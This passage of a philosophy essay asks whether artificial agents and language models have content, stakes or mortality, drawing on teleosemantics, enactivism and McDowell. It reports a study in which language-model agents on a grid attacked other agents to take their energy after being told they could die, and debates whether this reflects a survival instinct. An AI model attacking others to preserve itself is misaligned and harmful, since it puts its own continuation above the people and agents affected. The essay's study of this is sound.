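Chen and Chen count six earlier systems as meeting their three conditions, including the one in Yoshida and Man's *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). Its simplest version has two agents, only one of which can reach the food. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low, and it then stays low until the agent eats. The agent with the food can eat it or pass it to its partner. If either agent's energy is low for ten steps in a row, the run ends and a new one begins.

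When the agent with the food was rewarded only according to its own energy, it rarely shared. Showing the agent its partner's energy made little difference. It learned to share only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own. In a larger version, the agent had to read its partner's needs from outward expressions. Pairs lasted about 350 steps without the added drive and between about 2,100 and 2,800 steps with it.

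The agent that let its partner starve also ended its own run. If it had been trying to stay in existence, it would have had a good reason to share. But it was only regulating its energy level, a number we associate with staying alive, because its reward depended on that number alone and the end of the run brought no penalty.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that vulnerable agents in a shared world could come to help one another without being told to, because each has more options if the others survive. Yoshida and Man's experiments give this little support. In one version, an injured agent couldn't move until its partner fed it, but agents without the added drive still didn't learn to help. But these agents were very simple, and Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind agents that can plan far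 ahead.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used language models from 2024 and 2025 to control agents on a grid, and gave the agents no reward. They told each agent that it would die if its energy ran out and that it could take another agent's energy by killing it, but they didn't tell it to survive.

In one test, two agents with 20 units of energy each stood side by side with no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never attacked. These percentages are consistent with six trials per model, in which case 83 per cent would be five attacks. Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's rate fell to 17 per cent and one Gemini model's fell to zero, but the other Gemini model still attacked half the time.

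GPT-4o attacked less when an added sentence said the situation was only a game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its aggression may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct, but the result fits the opposite conclusion at least as well. The sentence changed the sort of story the model seemed to be in, while the agents' energy and the consequences of running out stayed the same. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. A model that has learned how desperate people talk can write that it needs energy to survive whether or not it needs anything, and GPT-4o carried on unchanged whichever agent died.

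In another test, the models had to fetch treasure across a poisoned area, after a warning that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. Three models always headed for the treasure when the path was safe, but did so in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. Three others always went ahead, even when it was poisoned. This doesn't show that the cautious models valued survival above the task, since a dead agent can't collect treasure. Even the models that always went ahead got only about 7 steps north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path.

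### Can a machine really die?

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, repeat John Searle's point that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. They are writing mainly about consciousness and understanding, but one could say the same about simulated hunger, since no body lacks food. They also deny that "tin-can" robots, their term for physical robots whose parts engineers made and organised, have any stake in what happens to them. They don't think living parts alone would change this. Nasuto and colleagues once connected a mobile robot to a culture of living rat neurons, and Bishop and Nasuto report no evidence that the combined system had any agency or understanding. It is not obvious what would have counted as such evidence.

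The comparison with a storm works for some things but not for others. A program that simulates a chess player really plays chess. Hunger seems more like the storm, because it involves a real lack of food, but a prediction seems more like a chess move. When Chen and Chen's agent estimates how a partner will respond, the estimate is real, and the partner's response can show it to be poor. So Bishop and Nasuto could be right that nothing is at stake for the agent, even if it has states that can be accurate or inaccurate.

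Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent mortal only if it can reach a state from which it can't continue and no outside reset will rescue it. The end of a run in most reinforcement learning therefore doesn't count as a death, because someone resets the agent and its surroundings afterward. The researchers add that mortality is relative to the agent, so engineers may be able to restore some of its parts even though nothing the agent itself can do will bring it back.

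That seems sensible, because some animals also come back from states in which they can do nothing. A wood frog's heart can stop when it freezes in winter and start again when it thaws in spring. A robot with a flat battery is in a similar position. But if the robot falls down a lift shaft, it may be damaged beyond repair, as a frozen frog might be if someone stepped on it.

But a robot's memory can outlast its body. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance for a machine would mean looking after its battery, its hardware or what it has learned. The answer matters if someone copies the robot's memory every night, because the fall then destroys the hardware but only one day's learning, and a new body could carry on from there. If the robot's states had content only because its existence was precarious, then whether its map of the building could be wrong might depend on whether a copy existed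 in another city, and it is hard to see why it would.

### Different verdicts on the same agent

Theories of function and theories of self-maintenance have different implications for Chen and Chen's agent. On theories that rely on natural selection, the agent has no functions of its own, because it has no ancestors and its designers gave it the ability to learn. Its estimate that a certain partner will protect it if it appeals then has only the content it gets from its designers. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) suggests that we might instead look for whatever counts as survival for an AI system. For a commercial model, that might be staying in use, but it is unclear whether this would be the model's success or the company's.

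Shea's theory leads to a different answer because it allows functions to come from learning, whoever built the learner. The agent appeals to this partner because appeals have brought protection before, so the estimate plausibly has content of its own. The agent's model of its own body doesn't, because the designers wrote it in and experience can't correct it. Oddly, the agent might then have original content about its partner but only derived content about its own health. On Shea's theory, the same would be true of the agent whose health was reset, since the reset doesn't affect how it learned about its partners.

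Theories of self-maintenance are less favourable to the agent. It doesn't make or repair any of its parts, and it stops at zero only because a rule in its program makes it stop. Bickhard could accept that it anticipates protection and can register when protection doesn't come, but would deny that it keeps itself in existence. According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), some who tie autonomy to self-maintenance require a metabolism, while others allow artificial forms of self-maintenance.

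On the more permissive view, the mortal agent might have standards of its own, while the agent whose health was reset would not. If content depended on having such standards, only the mortal agent's estimate could be wrong, even though both agents had formed their estimates from the same record of the same partner. This is a good reason not to make content depend on self-maintenance, although self-maintenance may still explain why an error is bad for only one of them.

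We can also separate having something to lose from having content by imagining two machines. The first is a program that keeps a score and permanently erases itself when the score reaches zero, with no copy anywhere. It has something to lose, but this doesn't make the score about anything. The second is a robot that delivers post around an office, has learned its way around by trial and error, and has a perfect backup. It has almost nothing to lose, yet if somebody moves a wall, its map of the corridor will be out of date and it will drive into the wall.

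An enactivist may say that the map is wrong only for the people who want their post. But unlike the drinks machine in Panama, the robot's map would still be wrong if its owners changed their minds about what they wanted. To correct it, they would have to move the wall back or let the robot learn the new route. If the robot also had needs of its own, the mistake could be bad for the robot as well as for the people waiting for their letters.

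## Are language models directed at the world without living in it?

A delivery robot learns where a corridor runs by driving along it, whereas a language model learns that the Seine runs through Paris from sentences people wrote. The model has never been near the river, and a wrong answer does it no harm. If its states or its answers are nevertheless about the Seine in their own right, then something other than an animal's way of life can make a state be about the world.

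Some philosophers think a language model is not the kind of thing that can mean anything. Others say that when it writes "the Seine", the words refer to the river only because of the people who build and use the model. A few think that training can give the model's internal states content of their own.

### No body, no stakes, no part in the conversation

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, require three things of an agent. It must produce, or at least sustain, itself as something distinct from its surroundings. It must have norms that arise from this self-maintenance, which some conditions help and others harm. It must also be the source of its interactions with its surroundings and adjust those interactions to suit its norms. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. Norms can also arise from a person's habits, which can sustain one another as metabolic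 processes do. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right, although her health doesn't depend on it.

"Transforming Agency" (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that ChatGPT does not meet three conditions for being an autonomous agent. The first is that an agent sustains itself through its own activity, whereas people keep ChatGPT running. The second is that an agent sets its own norms, whereas engineers chose the measure of error used to train ChatGPT. The third is that an agent initiates and sustains its interaction with its environment, which ChatGPT partly fails to do because it is inactive until it receives a prompt. The paper calls ChatGPT a "library-that-talks".

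Engineers can make a model less passive by building software around it that lets it keep notes, split a task into steps, criticise its own output, use tools such as a web browser and exchange messages with other models. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself written instructions. They accept that such additions make a model less purely reactive, but say that it still has no norms of its own.

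This argument is about agency, and it needs a further premise to show anything about content. The delivery robot doesn't maintain itself either, yet its map can be wrong. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros say a model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look, but they also report that newer "reasoning" models often have this kind of checking built in.

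In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) object to the idea that a language is a finished thing that enough text could capture. They see language as something people do together, an account that Chen and Chen turned into conditions for their simulated agent. Two people at a job interview are already cooperating before either speaks, and each remark eases one tension between them while creating others. For example, a candidate who deals with a hard question may then have to avoid seeming arrogant. The simplest real use of language would therefore look more like playing with an infant who can't yet talk than like producing grammatical sentences.

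Birhane and McGann say that a model's output is not the same phenomenon as human language, just as an Airbus is not a guide to how hummingbirds fly. They may be right about how people talk, but an Airbus does fly, so the comparison leaves open whether a model produces meaningful sentences in some other way. They also conclude only that current models cannot be "linguistic agents the way humans are".

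In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue mainly from how language works rather than from the model's lack of a body. They gave GPT-3, an early language model, a question from a survey about the pandemic, and it described feeling anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. Since it had no such experiences, they looked for another explanation of how it could write so convincingly. They argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how people use it. Written texts record part of that use, and a model can reproduce the patterns in the record, including clichés and biases. People also speak largely by rearranging familiar patterns, which is why the model's output makes sense to them. So a model's fluency is no evidence that it understands anything.

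Patterns in texts explain a good deal of what language models do, but this may not rule out that the models also represent things. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, complain that critics often move from "it predicts text" to "it just predicts text". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as a hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed linen and cotton but is also worth a hundred dollars. Durt and his colleagues have a better argument, because they offer the patterns as the best explanation of what models do. But a network might predict the patterns by keeping track of what the texts are about, in which case both explanations would be true.

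Cappelen and Dever go much further. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and argue that anything that does this must also have beliefs, desires and the rest of a mind. Their opponents dispute that observation. Barandiaran and Almendros think the user supplies the missing conversation partner, much as people do when they imagine talking to an absent friend.

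### Borrowed reference

Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb can still talk about Einstein. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, this is because the speaker got the name through a chain of people that leads back to Einstein. Steffen Koch has argued that language models join such chains through the texts they learn from.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this because training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count the "and"s in philosophy books without caring about their content. The essay argues that a model's names refer because its designers set out to build something that gives true answers. A thermostat's display of "70.3" can be true in the same way, though the thermostat has no intentions. Similarly, a bank's automatic message to "Samuel" may refer to a father rather than his son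 of the same name, even if nobody at the bank has either man in mind.

However, a general intention to build something truthful doesn't determine whom a particular name refers to. The designers have never heard of most of the people their model can name. When a model answers whether Tom Jones performed in Las Vegas, its answer is about the singer, not the hero of Fielding's novel. This must depend partly on the texts about each of them and on what the user meant. The bank's message also depends on a particular Samuel having filled in a form. The essay concedes that a model's output would mean nothing if people had not meant something by their posts. Perhaps the designers' purpose explains why the output counts as a statement, and the posts explain whom it is about.

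Barandiaran and Almendros likewise say that a model gets its intentionality second-hand from its training texts, and third-hand when its own earlier output guides what it writes next. This is a plausible account of the words a model produces, but the internal states that produce them might still have content of their own, just as a person copying out a sentence in a language she doesn't know can be thinking about lunch.

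### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every word leads only to more words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that a language model seems to be in the same position, except that it works with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols. They discuss a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands. After learning which signals tend to follow which, it cuts the cable and answers the islanders itself. It may send sensible messages about coconuts without knowing what a coconut is.

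Coelho Mollo and Millière think that for an internal state to be about a thing, it needs a link to the thing itself, which they call referential grounding. Connecting the model's word for a coconut to a picture of one wouldn't be enough, because we would then have to explain what makes the picture about coconuts. They borrow two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. The state must carry information about the thing, and a process of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

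They think that text satisfies the condition about information because the people who wrote it were dealing with the world. Even the order of words often matches the order of events, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici". The model's link to the world is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

The condition about selection is harder to meet, since a model first learns only to predict text. But engineers usually train it further. Suppose judges see two answers to the question about Paris, one naming the Seine and the other the Loire, and mark the more accurate one. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like that one. Over many such questions, training strengthens internal states that lead to accurate answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have acquired the function of carrying information about the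 world, because they were useful for producing answers that matched it. The states can fail at this function, as they do when a model makes something up.

They argue more tentatively that prediction alone could sometimes have the same effect. Possible descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a network may predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions.

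On this account, a network that had exactly the same settings as a trained one by chance would have no content, because, like Swampman, it would have no history. A body alone doesn't supply content either. The language model in SayCan, the Google robot that chose from a list of skills, gained no content from the robot's arm, because the robot's successes and failures never changed the model. In newer robots, training does connect a network's internal states with success in moving objects, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this could give the states further functions.

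They do not claim that models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks why grounding would matter without understanding. It would matter here because a state could then be wrong about the world without belonging to a creature that lives in it. On Shea's theory, which allows functions to come from learning, simple robots have states with this modest kind of content.

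The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage of training should determine whether a model has content, when models are already impressive without that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. That seems right, since simple animals may have states with content without doing anything very impressive.

### What do the judges select for?

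Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that teleosemantics doesn't transfer from frogs to language models. A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry, so the world selects among frogs. A model's training selects for text that satisfies human judges, so the model has contact with the world only through them. Cojocariu also objects that a fly controls the frog's signal from moment to moment, whereas fires are only among the distant causes of a network's states for the word "fire".

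Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their words soon change meaning, and "outside" comes to mean a place where they would suffocate. The model keeps recommending a walk outside for fresh air until engineers train it on texts from Mars.

These points don't show that the model's states lack content. The monkey that works for juice still learns about the world, although a psychologist controls its rewards. Nobody alive responds to Napoleon from moment to moment, but people still think about him. Cojocariu calls the model "a map of Earth carried to Mars", which is still a map of Earth. Out-of-date advice is wrong, and it couldn't be wrong without content, although Cojocariu could say that it has content only for the settlers who read it.

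A more serious difficulty is that judges reward what they *believe* to be accurate. Suppose most of them think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Training will then strengthen whatever states lead the model to say so. Those states have failed if their function is to track the truth, but succeeded if it is to track what judges will accept. Truth and what judges accept usually coincide, as flies and small dark specks do for a frog, so the dispute between Millikan and Neander about the frog arises again for the model.

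Some training depends less on opinion. Engineers can run the programs a model writes and reward the model when they pass a set of tests. People choose the tests, but whether a program passes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. The argument from selection is therefore stronger for a model's states about the programs it writes than for its states about Paris.

### What a network keeps track of

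Researchers have looked inside networks for states that keep track of what a text describes. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe in detail in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", and it learned to produce legal moves without being given the rules or shown a board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to tell from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, or about one square per board.

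A probe might find information that the network never uses. Neel Nanda and colleagues therefore changed the network's activity so that it encoded one of the opponent's pieces as the player's own. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. So the encoding of the board helps to determine which moves the network produces.

This is good evidence about how the network works, but it doesn't settle what the state represents. In Othello, the list of moves determines where every piece is, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated fact about the list. The network only ever received lists of moves. To say that the state is about the board, Coelho Mollo and Millière have to appeal to its function as well. They also admit that games are a special case, because the rules are fixed and success is clear. They expect prediction alone to produce such states only in limited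 areas of ordinary language.

In more recent work, Cojocariu reports that inside several networks, sentences that describe an encounter, such as "the dog jumped onto the couch", lie closer together than general statements such as "dogs are social animals". Cojocariu suggests that people write differently about things they are meeting than about things they are reasoning about. If so, the networks have picked up a real difference, but it is a difference between two ways of writing. The same internal activity may carry information about dogs, the people who met them and the sentences those people wrote.

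Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions taken from the main theories of representation, including that a state carries information, affects behaviour and results from selection. They are less sure that the models have beliefs and desires, because these also require stable dispositions to act.

### Putting McDowell's questions to a chat model and an agent

McDowell's 1994 paper doesn't discuss language models, so what follows extends its argument to them. Because he thinks there is only "as if" content inside a frog, he would not be much impressed by content inside a network. He would ask whether there is a whole that, like the frog, lives competently in an environment.

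A chat model deals only with the text of a conversation. It does this well, but with a lot of help. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that the user can keep steering the conversation and ignore the model's mistakes. When the user leaves, the model has nothing left to deal with. It is hard to find an environment here that the model inhabits.

Suppose a company leaves a software agent running for a week to maintain its website. The agent reads error reports, edits files, runs tests and keeps notes. Luciano Floridi has argued that reality consists of information and that artificial agents "already share the same ontology with their environment". On that view, the company's files are an environment the agent belongs to. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that this makes agency too easy to attain. Someone blown against a bicycle by the wind hasn't acted, as they would have by reaching for it, and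 a system's output likewise isn't an action just because it has effects.

Their reply concerns what counts as an action, not what counts as an environment. We can accept that the agent has surroundings without believing that everything is information. A file is a real thing, deleting it has real consequences, and its contents may differ from the agent's notes about them. Unlike someone who can't control where the wind blows them, the agent can try another edit if one fails a test.

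Whether agents are *competent* is partly an empirical question. Barandiaran and Almendros worried that small errors would add up if no person was there to catch them. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete fifty steps without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. But agents have improved quickly. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent did only 2.5 per cent of its real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, and later agents have done much better.

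McDowell's two controls then give a sensible result. To look after the website as well as it does, the agent would have to be informed of which pages fail to load, and the error reports put it in a position to find out. But as with the robot that steered between obstacles, we can use the controls to work out what the agent is informed of only if it can be informed of anything.

It is also unclear what "the agent" is. The network can take part in thousands of unrelated conversations at once, and McDowell would presumably regard it as only a part of an agent, like a brain. The character that users meet is an even worse candidate, because a line of instructions can replace it with a different character without affecting what the system can do. The best candidate is the whole deployed system, including the network, its instructions, its notes and its tools, since this is what repairs the website.

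Even this whole has vague boundaries. If engineers install a newer network, the resulting system may share little with the earlier one except its notes. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such a system belongs to the model, the whole arrangement, a planning component or a loop that runs over time. They suggest that different components may get their content in different ways. McDowell doesn't have to choose among such candidates in his paper, because a frog's boundaries are obvious.

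A final question is whether the agent's competence is its own. Its origin in human writing and training can't settle this, because people owe their second nature to those who brought them up, and frogs owe their skills to evolution. It seems more relevant that the agent can recover from a failed edit without help, whereas a chat model often relies on the user to notice that something has gone wrong.

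The company decided what counts as success for the agent, much as a gardener works to her client's plans. But gardening is only part of her life, while the agent does nothing except its task of repairing websites. The agent inhabits its environment to some extent if that means dealing with it fairly well, but not if it means having a life there. McDowell treats the two as the same because they go together in animals.

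### Language without an animal life

A language model is the reverse of McDowell's deer, which can drink from a pond but can't reflect on it. The model can write that the pond would exist even if no animal ever drank there, and argue well for this, but it has never been thirsty. McDowell thinks that learning a language transforms the life of a creature that already perceives and acts, but a language model has no such life to transform.

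In Cojocariu's account of this transformation, a child first meets dogs, then hears the word "dog" while meeting them, and later learns to use it in general statements such as "dogs are mammals". She fully refers to dogs only when she can move between the two uses. Language models start with the general statements and never get beyond them, and Cojocariu holds that nothing can go through the stages in a different order.

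Children may learn in that order, but that doesn't rule out other orders. Engineers now take networks that have already learned from text and images and train them to control robots, so the words come before the cups and drawers. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this training selects some internal states because they help the robot choose successful actions. Cojocariu would answer that adding a camera is not enough, because a child meets things one after another, from a particular place, and they matter to her. An engineer could have a robot learn from one place and in sequence. If the remaining objection is that things don't matter to the robot, it is the enactivists' point about stakes and needs the same defence.

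McDowell would probably be more interested in reasons. The woman who turned right at the crossing could explain afterwards that there was a signpost. A software agent can also say that it changed a file because a test failed, but its explanation is weaker evidence of why it acted. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* reports that ChatGPT, when asked why its accounts of its own workings were often right, answered that it was reproducing published facts and not looking inside itself. Similarly, an agent's stated reason might be what a programmer would typically write there, and have little to do with what led to the edit.

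We could change the test result and see whether the agent still edits the file. This would show whether the result influenced the agent, but a dog's flight also depends on whether there is danger. For McDowell, a rational creature can ask whether a reason is good enough. An agent that left the file alone because it had worked out that the test was faulty would come much closer to doing this. McDowell could object that the agent has no experience on which to base its judgement. But the agent would be relying on a result from the program it was working on, and not only on what people had written.
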